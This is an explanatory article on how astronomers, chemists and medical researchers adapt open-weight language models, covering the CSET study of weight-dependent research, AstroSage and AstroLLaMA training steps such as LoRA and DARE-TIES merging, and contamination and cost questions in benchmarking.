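# How scientists outside computer science build research tools on open-weight language models

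## Open-weight models and why scientists build on them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their best models but keep them on their own servers. Others, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, publish models that anyone can download. Over the past few years, researchers in astronomy, chemistry, biology and medicine have further trained downloadable models on material from their own fields and run them on their own computers. AstroSage, for example, is an astronomy assistant built on Meta's Llama models.

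A model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers called weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next in the text gets a higher probability.

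This long first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which only continues text. If asked "What is a pulsar?", it may explain, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. Developers therefore train it further on example requests paired with good answers to produce an instruct model, the kind people use in chatbots. Many developers publish both versions, so a scientist has to choose between them. A base model is the more natural choice for training on a field's literature. An instruct model already follows directions, but further training can damage that ability, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

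### What "open" means

People use the word "open" loosely. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download the trained weights and run them. Examples are Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Lambert reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the EleutherAI group. "Fully open" is a clearer name for these. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind them. Closed models, such as Claude and the main GPT models, are available only through the developer's website or an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on another machine.

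Most models that people call open are only open-weight. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open source, reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for.

If a model scores 90% on a graduate astronomy exam, the score partly measures memory if the exam was in the training data, a problem called contamination. Nobody outside the company can check for this without the data. Some open-weight models also have licences that restrict their use.

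### From a downloaded model to a research tool

A group usually starts by choosing a backbone, the general-purpose model it will adapt. Size is often the deciding factor. Each weight is commonly stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory just to load, and one with 70 billion needs about 140. Storing each weight in 4 bits, a form of quantization, reduces the memory needed for the 70-billion-weight model to about 35 gigabytes but makes it somewhat less accurate.

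The group then adapts the model. In continued pretraining, it keeps training the model to predict the next token, now on the field's own papers or records. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model on example requests and good answers. Some groups also merge the weights of several versions of a model into one. Many tools combine these methods, and some groups skip continued pretraining because it needs far more text and computing time than the other methods.

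To run the adapted model, the group needs an inference engine, software such as vLLM or Ollama that loads the weights and generates the output. The group also has to check the model on test questions or against experts' judgments. The most informative comparison is often with the unadapted model, since training can make a model worse. The tool may then serve as a chat assistant for colleagues, or it may work through a hundred thousand abstracts and fill in a table, in which case its output becomes research data.

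### What access to weights makes possible

The most systematic study of how much of this work requires the weights is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The researchers chose eight families of open-weight models released between 2019 and April 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, and searched for papers that name one of them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family, about 550 in all, and kept those with at least one use of the model that a closed model's API would not have allowed. That left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates.

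From these papers, and from a smaller set on closed models, they drew up eight uses. A paper can appear under several.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Are weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or subject | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Study a model's internal workings | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | Yes |
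| Modification | Change a model in other ways, for instance to handle longer texts | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Expand a model's general knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how models run on particular machines | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Send requests and study the answers | Not counted | No |

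By contrast, Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, and in all of them the researchers prompted the model without fine-tuning it. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the company's API.

Several of the open-model papers describe domain tools like those above. Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. One of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading closed models of the time, on many chemistry tasks. Another team continued pretraining Llama-2 on medical articles and guidelines. A group at Cairo University connected an image model trained on chest X-rays to a language model to help radiologists write reports.

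The study is good evidence of what weights allow. It is much weaker evidence of what scientists typically do, for a few reasons:

- Most of the papers are in computer science and AI. The 27% for compression probably reflects people who study compression more than chemists who need it.
- Miller and colleagues dropped papers whose authors only prompted an open model. The shares therefore describe research that needs weights, and say nothing about how much research on open models that is.
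- The search missed papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract, which may be common in fields where the model is just a piece of equipment.
- The papers end in 2024, and the newest model families date from April of that year. DeepSeek R1, Kimi and OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss all came later.

Miller and colleagues put fine-tuning under "mostly" because OpenAI let customers fine-tune some closed models, with up to 512 megabytes of data, a handful of settings and no view of what changed inside the model. All eight fine-tuning papers in the closed-model sample relied on this service. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had not used the service before. Existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted on its developer forum under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning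 availability*. Researchers who used the service will soon have to download a model to adapt one, though other companies may still offer something similar.

### Reasons for and against

Of the reasons scientists build on open-weight models, the CSET study best documents the freedom to modify them. Some researchers add that closed models limit what scientists can infer from an experiment. The other common reasons are more mundane.

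Scientists build on open-weight models partly to keep data private. Hospital records often cannot leave the hospital, and many scientists would rather not send unpublished results to a company that builds research tools itself. In the essay *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, Carly (2026), an adviser on open science, describes running a downloaded model locally as perhaps the cleanest way to avoid leaks. Running an open-weight model on a rented cloud service still sends the data to somebody else's machine.

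APIs charge by the token, so cost matters once the job is large. Processing 300,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each takes 3 billion tokens, so every dollar in the price per million tokens adds $3,000 to a single pass. Projects usually need more than one pass, because people revise their instructions and start again. Mozilla's analysts put the best open model in September 2026 three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Running a small model on a machine the university already owns can cost much less than that. For a few hundred questions, though, an API is almost certainly cheaper than buying a graphics card.

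Open weights also give scientists a fixed version of a model. When a company retires a model, nobody can replicate findings that rest on it, as Miller and colleagues point out. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 set July 23 as the shutdown date for a group of models with version dates between December 2024 and March 2025. The oldest was 19 months old by then, less time than many research projects take from first analysis to publication. Downloaded weights stay available for as long as someone keeps a copy, although identical weights do not guarantee identical output.

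The main reason not to use open-weight models is that the strongest models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which is the relevant figure for a laboratory that cannot use Chinese models.

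The three-month lag is for the best open-weight model, and most scientists use models that are further behind. Most of the models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion weights, because that is what fits on one graphics processor or a small cluster, and models of that size lag more. Running them also takes hardware and know-how that many groups outside computer science lack. Whether the lag matters depends on the task. Fernando Pérez of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Carly quotes, calls the big frontier models "complete overkill for many, many real-world tasks". That seems right for extracting a temperature from a methods section, but much less so for checking a long derivation.

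### Specialised models next to chatbots

In practice, scientists do not have to settle on one model. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models for science, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Most of the authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, which develop Gemini and also AlphaFold, the best-known specialised model in science. MIT FutureTech, a university research group, also took part.

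According to a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), the inventory holds 2,690 models and covers all 26 fields and 83% of the subfields in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Besides adapted language models, it includes weather forecasting models, programs that read medical images, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) notes that most AI models for science come from academic and government institutions, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI.

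Codreanu and colleagues found that general chatbots and specialised models complement each other, with little overlap in their tasks. Scientists use chatbots for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulated data and classification. DeepTech gives the example of a life scientist who searches the literature and writes data-processing scripts with a general model, predicts a protein's structure with AlphaFold, and then uses another specialised model to simulate how the protein moves.

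The finding is plausible, but it rests on the use of one company's chatbot. In an OpenAI study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In the Gemini data, according to DeepTech, the largest category was quantitative analysis and modelling, at about 42%. The numbers are hard to compare because the two teams sorted the messages differently and studied different people. Neither set of logs covers open-weight models on scientists' own machines, and no comparable record exists for those.

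Whichever model they use, scientists spend a good deal of time checking its output. The scientists in the Google survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter, as Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three quarters. The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited the 637 respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

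How scientists check results varies a lot by field. A mathematician can often run a proof through software that verifies each step, while a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in an experiment. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) asked Codreanu whether better models would eliminate this work. Codreanu said they would not do so completely, because replication and expert judgment are part of the scientific method.

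## Training a model on a field's literature

AstroSage is one of the best-documented cases of scientists training a general model on their own field's papers. A team led by Tijmen de Haan of KEK, Japan's particle-physics laboratory, made a version with 8 billion weights in 2024 and one with 70 billion in 2025, both from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Some of the same people had already built AstroLLaMA, which did worse on astronomy questions than the Llama model it started from. The two projects followed similar steps, and their differences help explain when this kind of training works.

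The AstroSage-70B team continued pretraining Meta's Llama base model on astronomy texts, fine-tuned it on questions and answers, and then merged it with other versions of Llama.

### Collecting and cleaning the text

The corpus was first built for the smaller model. De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, collected about 250,000 papers on astrophysics and general relativity from arXiv, the free server where physicists and astronomers post their work. They added nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks, for a total of 3.3 billion tokens. To find the Wikipedia articles, they searched the astronomy categories and their subcategories, then removed pages containing words such as "deity" and "mythological", a sensible precaution because many planets are named after gods. The team left out the review articles used to create AstroMLab-1,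 the exam of 4,425 multiple-choice questions that is the main test of these models.

Most of the papers were PDF files, so the team ran them through Nougat, a program that reads page images and writes out the text and equations. Nougat makes mistakes, and 250,000 papers were too many to proofread by hand. The team instead looked for errors using a language model's loss, the number that training reduces.

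That number is the next-token loss, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model predicted it with certainty, and a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. Raising e to the power −L converts a loss L into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.55, and a loss of 2.3 to about 0.10. A few very badly predicted tokens pull this average down sharply. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e to the power L, or one divided by the average probability. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10.

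De Haan and colleagues split the corpus into paragraphs and calculated the perplexity of each, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Some paragraphs reached a trillion, as strings of garbled symbols can. They deleted the 2% with the highest perplexity and reassembled the documents from the rest. The filter also catches tables, so it probably removed some good data.

For the larger model, de Haan, Ting and colleagues describe two further repairs in *AstroSage*, a 2025 workshop paper. One program fixed broken characters, and a set of rules removed passages that Nougat had repeated over and over. The papers still stop at January 2024, and covering later ones would take more training.

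### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining works like the original pretraining but uses the field's texts. An epoch is one pass through the whole corpus, and AstroSage-70B was trained for two and a half epochs.

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, is the main danger at this stage. The same weights hold a model's French, its arithmetic and whatever it learned about galaxies from the open web. If every training example is an astrophysics paper, the adjustments that improve predictions on astrophysics can damage the model's other abilities, and no other examples correct the damage.

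To fix this, the team mixed in ordinary web pages, a practice called replay. They drew new random samples for each epoch from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, so that the model never saw the same pages twice. De Haan and colleagues write that replay "proved crucial", though they give no scores from a run without it.

The run took about 168,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It used 2,048 processors at once, which works out to about three and a half days. A 70-billion-weight model is too big to train on one processor, so each group of 64 processors shared one copy of the model, and the 32 groups processed different parts of the corpus at the same time.

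Users of a shared machine must also work within its rules. On Frontier, a job of the size that de Haan and colleagues used for the 8-billion-parameter model could run for at most 12 hours. That allowed only a limited number of adjustments to the model, so each one had to be large. The model learned too little when the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, was too low, and training broke down when it was too high. For the final run, the team used the highest rate that still worked, but they would have preferred a longer job on fewer processors.

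### LoRA, a cheaper way to train

Few scientific groups can get 168,000 hours on a supercomputer. Many use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and trains a correction, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices:

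W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the software can add the two. The group trains only the 32,768 numbers in B and the 32,768 in A, a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 in W₀. The 8 is called the rank. Each row of BA has to be a mixture of the same eight rows in A, so the correction can change the model in only eight independent directions per matrix.

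B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves like the original. After training, the group can permanently add BA to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. In practice, the software also multiplies BA by a constant that sets the strength of the correction.

LoRA saves memory as well as arithmetic. Besides the weights, the usual training software stores two running averages for every number it trains, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, so full training takes about three times the memory of the weights alone. For a 70-billion-weight model, full training takes 420 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the weights. With LoRA, the software stores these averages only for A and B. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

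Nguyen, Ting and colleagues (*AstroLLaMA*, 2023) built the first model of that name by training Llama-2-7B with LoRA on the abstracts of astronomy papers. They used four graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each, and also stored the frozen weights in 4 bits to save more memory.

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as full training, and sometimes better. They tested it on tasks such as classifying sentences and turning questions into database queries, where the model mostly has to learn a format. Their experiments do not show whether a rank of 8 is enough for a model to learn the contents of a quarter of a million papers.

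### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example conversations. The team computed the loss only on the assistant's words, so that the model would learn to answer questions rather than imitate how users phrase them.

No archive of millions of good astronomy conversations exists, so de Haan and colleagues generated one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a language model wrote more than 11 million question-and-answer pairs from the papers in the corpus. A language model then graded each pair on whether the answer was correct, whether the question made sense without the paper, whether an astronomer would care about it, and its overall quality. The team kept the 8.8 million pairs that got full marks on all four criteria.

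Using language models to write and grade training examples can produce more of them than any group of astronomers could by hand. The quality control is weaker, because the team checked only a small number of the grades themselves. The grader was also not very strict, giving 80% of the examples full marks on everything. If the model that wrote an example misunderstood a paper, the grader may well have shared the misunderstanding.

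The team wanted people to be able to mention a paper in conversation, so they added questions about titles, dates, arXiv numbers and first authors. This part of the plan failed, because the trained model still could not reliably name a paper's first author from its arXiv number. De Haan and colleagues think more epochs or a higher learning rate might help, but a database lookup would do the job without training.

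For AstroSage-70B, the team used a broader mixture. De Haan and colleagues list the shares by file size for the version of May 2025:

- About 41% was reasoning data published by Nvidia, in which answers to science, mathematics, coding and chat questions come with the steps written out.
- About 31% was astronomy questions and answers, mostly the pairs made for the smaller model.
- About 19% was OpenHermes 2.5, a public set of general instructions.
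- The remaining 9% or so was a mixture of smaller sets.

More than half of the training material for the astronomy assistant was not specific to astronomy. The reasoning examples gave the model an optional mode in which it writes out its thinking before answering. This mode made little difference on AstroMLab-1, whose questions mostly test recall. In October 2025 the team released a revised model, again fine-tuned on reasoning, general and astronomy questions. The fine-tuning took about 43,000 GPU-hours, up from 13,000 in May.

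### Merging

Meta fine-tuned its instruct models far more extensively than a university group can. To benefit from some of that work, the last step of the AstroSage recipe directly combines the weights of the team's model with those of Meta's instruct model. The October version of AstroSage-70B is 85% the team's model and 15% Meta's.

Merging involves no training. It averages the two models' weights, and the result works because both models started from the same backbone, so a weight at a given position does roughly the same job in each. The team used MergeKit, which Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe in *Arcee's MergeKit*. The software loads only the pieces it needs at each moment, so it can merge large models on a laptop without a graphics processor.

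The team's method, DARE-TIES, combines two procedures. Both deal with the changes that training made to a common base model. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed DARE, which thins out the changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed TIES, which settles disagreements between models. Together they work like this:

1. For each model, subtract the base model's weights. What remains is the list of changes that training made.
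2. Delete a random share p of the changes, and multiply the surviving ones by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, one change in ten survives and becomes ten times as large. On average the total effect stays the same.
3. For each weight, add up the changes from all the models. If the sum is positive, the merged weight will move up, and if it is negative, down.
4. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction, ignore the others, and add the result to the base model's weight.

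Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model. Training raised it by 0.004 in the astronomy model and lowered it by 0.006 in Meta's instruct model, and step 2 deletes neither change. Weighted by shares of 85% and 15%, the changes become +0.0034 and −0.0009. Their sum is positive, so the merge drops Meta's negative change, and the merged weight is 0.504. A plain weighted average would have given 0.5025, weakening what the astronomy model learned. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts like this even when they merged only two models.

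Yu and colleagues used a method called DARE to delete 90% and sometimes 99% of the weight changes made by fine-tuning, with little loss of ability. Fine-tuning changes most weights by less than 0.002, and many of those changes are redundant. Yu and colleagues found that DARE no longer works with continued pretraining, where the changes quickly reach about 0.03.

That is a problem for anyone who merges a model trained on a field's literature, but the AstroSage team's settings avoided at least part of it. When de Haan and colleagues merged the 8-billion-parameter model, they set the density to full, so MergeKit deleted nothing. Step 2 then had no effect, leaving only the vote and the weighted average.

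For the May version of AstroSage-70B, the AstroSage team used its own continued-pretraining model as the base for the merge. The fine-tuned AstroSage differs from that base only by its fine-tuning, so the difference should be small. The three other Llama models in the mixture differ more, because their differences from the base include the whole of the continued pretraining in reverse. Those three models made up 30% of the mixture, so the merge probably improved conversation but undid some of what the model had learned from the literature.

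### Why AstroLLaMA got worse

AstroLLaMA looked like a success at first. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 77 million tokens from astronomy abstracts, which lowered its perplexity on such text from about 10 to 6.55. This means the probability it gave a typical next token rose from about 0.10 to 0.15. The model also continued unfinished abstracts in a convincing style, although Nguyen and colleagues warned that it made up numbers.

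*AstroLLaMA-Chat* (Perkowski, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot made by adding the introductions and conclusions of papers to the training data and then fine-tuning the model for conversation. The researchers compared some of its answers with those of GPT-4 and Llama-2 and judged it better on very specialised topics, such as how many independent dimensions the chemical composition of stars has. They called the improvement modest and said they would measure it properly later.

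Later in 2024, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues reported in *AstroMLab 2* how the models did on the AstroMLab-1 exam. The chatbot got 41.4% of the questions right, while Llama-2-7B, the model it was built on, got 50.3%. Guessing would get 25%.

To find out which stage of training had done the damage, Pan and colleagues tested the models in three ways.

- In the conversation test, the instruct model explains its reasoning and then gives an answer in a fixed format. This is closest to how people use an assistant. It also requires the model to follow instructions.
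- In the next-token test on the base model, the model sees two solved examples, then a question with its four options and the word "Answer:". The researchers look at which letter the model considers most probable. The model does not have to converse at all.
- In the next-token test on the instruct model, they do the same after fine-tuning. If the score holds up here but falls in conversation, the model can still pick out the right answer and has trouble giving it in the required way.

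They also trained two new sizes of model, from Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Conversation | Next token, instruct model | Next token, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 51.3 |
| AstroLLaMA-2-7B | 41.4 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.9 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| AstroLLaMA-3-8B, trained on paper sections | 61.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
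| AstroLLaMA-3-8B, trained on summaries | 69.0 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| AstroLLaMA-2-70B | 64.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |

Continued pretraining raised the 70-billion-parameter model's base score from 73.9 to 76.0. With 4,425 questions, the sampling error on each score is about 0.65 points, so the gain is small but probably real. The model kept its astronomy knowledge through fine-tuning, since the instruct version still scored 75.4 on the next-token test, but fine-tuning failed to make it a good assistant. In conversation it scored 64.7, six points below Meta's own instruct model.

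Pan and colleagues blamed the fine-tuning set, which they had reused from AstroLLaMA-Chat to keep the comparison fair. GPT-4 had written 10,356 of its roughly 30,000 examples from astronomy abstracts, and the other two-thirds came from general collections. Changing the training settings did not help, but larger sets of questions drawn from the astronomy literature did, in tests that were then unpublished.

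The fine-tuning set cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the 7-billion-parameter model's score had already dropped from 51.3 to 44.3 before any fine-tuning. This looks like forgetting during continued pretraining, which a better set of questions would not have prevented. The fall in perplexity was also misleading, because the model had become better at predicting the text of astronomy abstracts but worse at answering questions about astronomy.

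The two 8-billion-parameter models had practically the same base scores and went through the same fine-tuning, but one scored 61.8 in conversation and the other 69.0. They differed in the text used for continued pretraining. The weaker model was trained on abstracts, introductions and conclusions, which the team had extracted from the papers' source files and cleaned imperfectly. The stronger one was trained on whole-paper summaries written by small language models. So the quality of the literature text can affect how well a model responds to later fine-tuning, even when the base models score about the same on the next-token test.

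### What AstroSage-8B changed

AstroSage-8B scored 80.9% on the same exam, against 72.9% for its backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. The team had changed nearly everything:

| | AstroLLaMA-3-8B | AstroSage-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sections or summaries of papers | Full papers, Wikipedia, textbooks |
| Continued pretraining | 1 epoch, about 32 GPU-hours | 2 epochs, about 15,000 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 30,000, a third on astronomy | 8.8 million on astronomy, plus general sets |
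| Fine-tuning | 1 epoch, about 12 GPU-hours | 6 epochs, about 14,000 GPU-hours |
| Merging | None | 25% Meta's instruct model |

The two teams used different processors, so the hours are only roughly comparable, but the choice of processor does not explain a several-hundred-fold difference.

With this many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Pan and colleagues did report a preliminary finding that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full text of all the astrophysics papers on arXiv, even in a cleaner version, performed no better than the base model it started from, whereas training on carefully chosen material from elsewhere did help. The textbooks and Wikipedia articles may therefore have mattered more than their share of the corpus suggests.

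De Haan and colleagues tested whether merging had improved the exam score by adding astronomy knowledge or only by making the model better at taking the exam. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy of the unmerged model on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same answer format. It scored almost the same as the merged model. Apparently, Meta's weights had contributed the skill of answering questions in the required form, and the astronomy knowledge came from the earlier stages.

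The team also checked which general abilities the model had lost. Before merging, it did worse than Meta's instruct model on five of six general tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and graduate-level science. Merging recovered much of the loss, but the final model remained clearly weaker on a test of following precise instructions. An astronomy exam doesn't measure this weakness, which matters for a tool that has to return its results in a set format.

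*AstroReview* (2025), which describes a system for reviewing telescope proposals, argues that a heavily specialised model would make a poor interactive reviewer because of catastrophic forgetting. AstroSage-8B's results partly support this concern. The model regained most of its general abilities only after the merge, and its ability to follow instructions did not fully recover.

The computing time required is a more serious obstacle to repeating this approach. Pan and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a 70-billion-parameter model on the full astronomy literature would take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, which they said was often infeasible for academic groups. AstroSage-70B took 168,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining alone, which was possible because Oak Ridge gave the team time on Frontier. A department that wants to repeat the training with a newer base model has to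 secure that much computing time again.

### Medical models

Meditron-7B is Llama-2-7B with continued pretraining on a curated medical corpus, so it shares the first half of the AstroSage recipe. Goddard and colleagues merged it with Meta's Llama-2 chat model, without medical fine-tuning first, and compared several merging methods. The scores are percentages on three medical tests and one general knowledge test.

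| Model | US medical licensing exam | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 35.9 | 35.5 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.4 | 24.1 | 71.4 | 33.1 |
| Merged, plain average | 39.1 | 36.7 | 75.6 | 48.4 |
| Merged, TIES | 38.7 | 32.3 | 75.6 | 45.0 |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 36.4 | 27.6 | 72.2 | 41.2 |

Meditron was trained on far more medical text than the chat model but did worse on two of the three medical tests. On MedMCQA, which has four options per question, it scored at the level of guessing. Like AstroLLaMA, it had lost much of its ability to answer questions, and merging restored that ability. The plain average of the two models scored higher than either one on every test in the table.

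DARE-TIES, the method behind AstroSage, came last among the merges. Goddard and colleagues write that all the merged models beat Meditron on the medical tests, but in their results the DARE-TIES merge scored two points below it on the licensing exam. The likely reason, identified by Yu and colleagues, is that changes from continued pretraining, like Meditron's, are too large for random deletion. This is a single experiment with small and fairly weak models, and the gaps of a point or less are probably noise. Still, a group that merges a literature-trained model should try a plain average first and test deletion before using it.

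Some medical projects leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a model that drafts doctors' notes. Its developers started from Llama-2-13B and used LoRA with a rank of 8 in every phase of training, so they trained less than 1% as many weights as the model contains. Their goal was narrower than AstroSage's, since a clinical note is one kind of document with a fairly fixed form. A small correction to a general model is a reasonable choice for such a task, and many hospitals and universities could get the hardware it requires.

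## Whether specialised models beat general ones

A group that trains its own model wants it to beat the model it started from. It also has to compete with the best general models, which keep improving while the group trains. Astronomers have tested AstroSage against both, and the outcome depends heavily on the task.

### An exam written by a language model

Most of the evidence for AstroSage comes from AstroMLab-1, the multiple-choice exam. Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024, *AstroMLab 1*) built it from 885 articles published between 1963 and 2023 in the Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics, a journal that invites leading researchers to summarise their subfields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five questions from each article, with four options each, for a total of 4,425 questions.

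To prevent some common faults, the instructions to Gemini required each question to make sense to someone who had not read the article. The four options also had to be about the same length, because Gemini tended to make the correct one the longest. One question is why very bright quasars become rarer as astronomers look back to the early universe. The correct answer is that fewer of the massive black holes that could grow into quasars had formed. Someone who has read about this will pick the answer quickly, but it is hard to work out otherwise.

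Experts checked only a sample of the questions. Ting and colleagues accept that some of the official answers are wrong or out of date, particularly those from older reviews, so even an astronomer who answered every question correctly would lose some marks.

For AstroSage-70B, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *AstroMLab 4*, used a shorter version. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove questions that nobody could answer without a particular paper, such as those about one study's numerical results. That left 3,846 questions, on which they tested 119 models. Some of the scores:

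| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.4 |
| AstroSage-70B | 89.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5 |
| AstroSage-8B | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 |
| Astronomers | about 67 |

The two AstroSage models beat their backbones by 6.5 and 6.2 points. The sampling error of a score p on n questions is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), or about half a point here, so these gains are too large to be chance. AstroSage-70B is level with GPT-5.2, and the 1.3-point lead of Gemini 3.0 Flash could partly be chance. The general models in the table date from late 2025, and all three companies have released stronger ones since.

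On the original 4,425 questions, AstroSage-8B led the Llama model it was built on by 8 points. Removing the questions tied to individual papers raised Llama's score by 2.8 points and AstroSage's by 1.0. Some of the original lead may have come from those questions, although differences in the prompts could also have contributed.

The figure for astronomers deserves much less weight than the others. It comes from *AstroMLab 3* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024), the paper on AstroSage-8B. Two experts from the team each answered about a hundred questions from the original exam, without looking anything up, at around 30 seconds a question, and both scored about 68%. With about a hundred questions, each score has a sampling error of nearly five points, and 30 seconds is enough time to remember an answer but rarely enough to work one out. The comparison shows that the models remember more of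 the literature than these two astronomers did.

### Contamination

This kind of exam is meant to test what a model learned in training, so a result is contaminated only if the model was trained on the questions themselves or the reviews they were based on. AstroSage's own training corpus excluded the reviews, but Llama's original training data, which Meta has not published, may have included them.

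Ting and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing scores on reviews from different years. If a model had memorised the reviews, its score should drop for those published after its training data ended. GPT-4, whose data ended around the beginning of 2022, did as well on reviews from 2022 and 2023 as on slightly earlier ones. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because a review published in 2023 mostly summarises papers that were already available. The questions are now public, so the developers of newer models may have trained on them, knowingly or not.

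### The cost advantage

De Haan and colleagues argue for AstroSage-70B on price as well as accuracy. They estimate that running it over the whole astrophysics section of arXiv, about 3 billion tokens, would cost about $1,000, compared with $10,000 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. They also estimate that it is 35 to 75 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

These numbers come from price lists. For each closed model, the team averaged the prices of input and output tokens. For AstroSage, it used the price that hosting companies charge for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, since the two need the same amount of computation. It then combined price and accuracy into a value score, with GPT-4 as the zero point:

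Value = (score − 77.8)/3.5 + log₁₀(GPT-4's cost ÷ the model's cost)

The combined rating compares each model with GPT-4, which scored 77.8, and treats 3.5 points of accuracy as equal to a tenfold difference in price. The 3.5 comes from Ting and colleagues, who found that within one company's range of models, a tenfold higher price typically buys about 3.5 more points. AstroSage-70B gets 3.20 for accuracy and 2.35 for costing about 220 times less than GPT-4, for a total of 5.55. Gemini 3.0 Flash is more accurate but totals 4.98.

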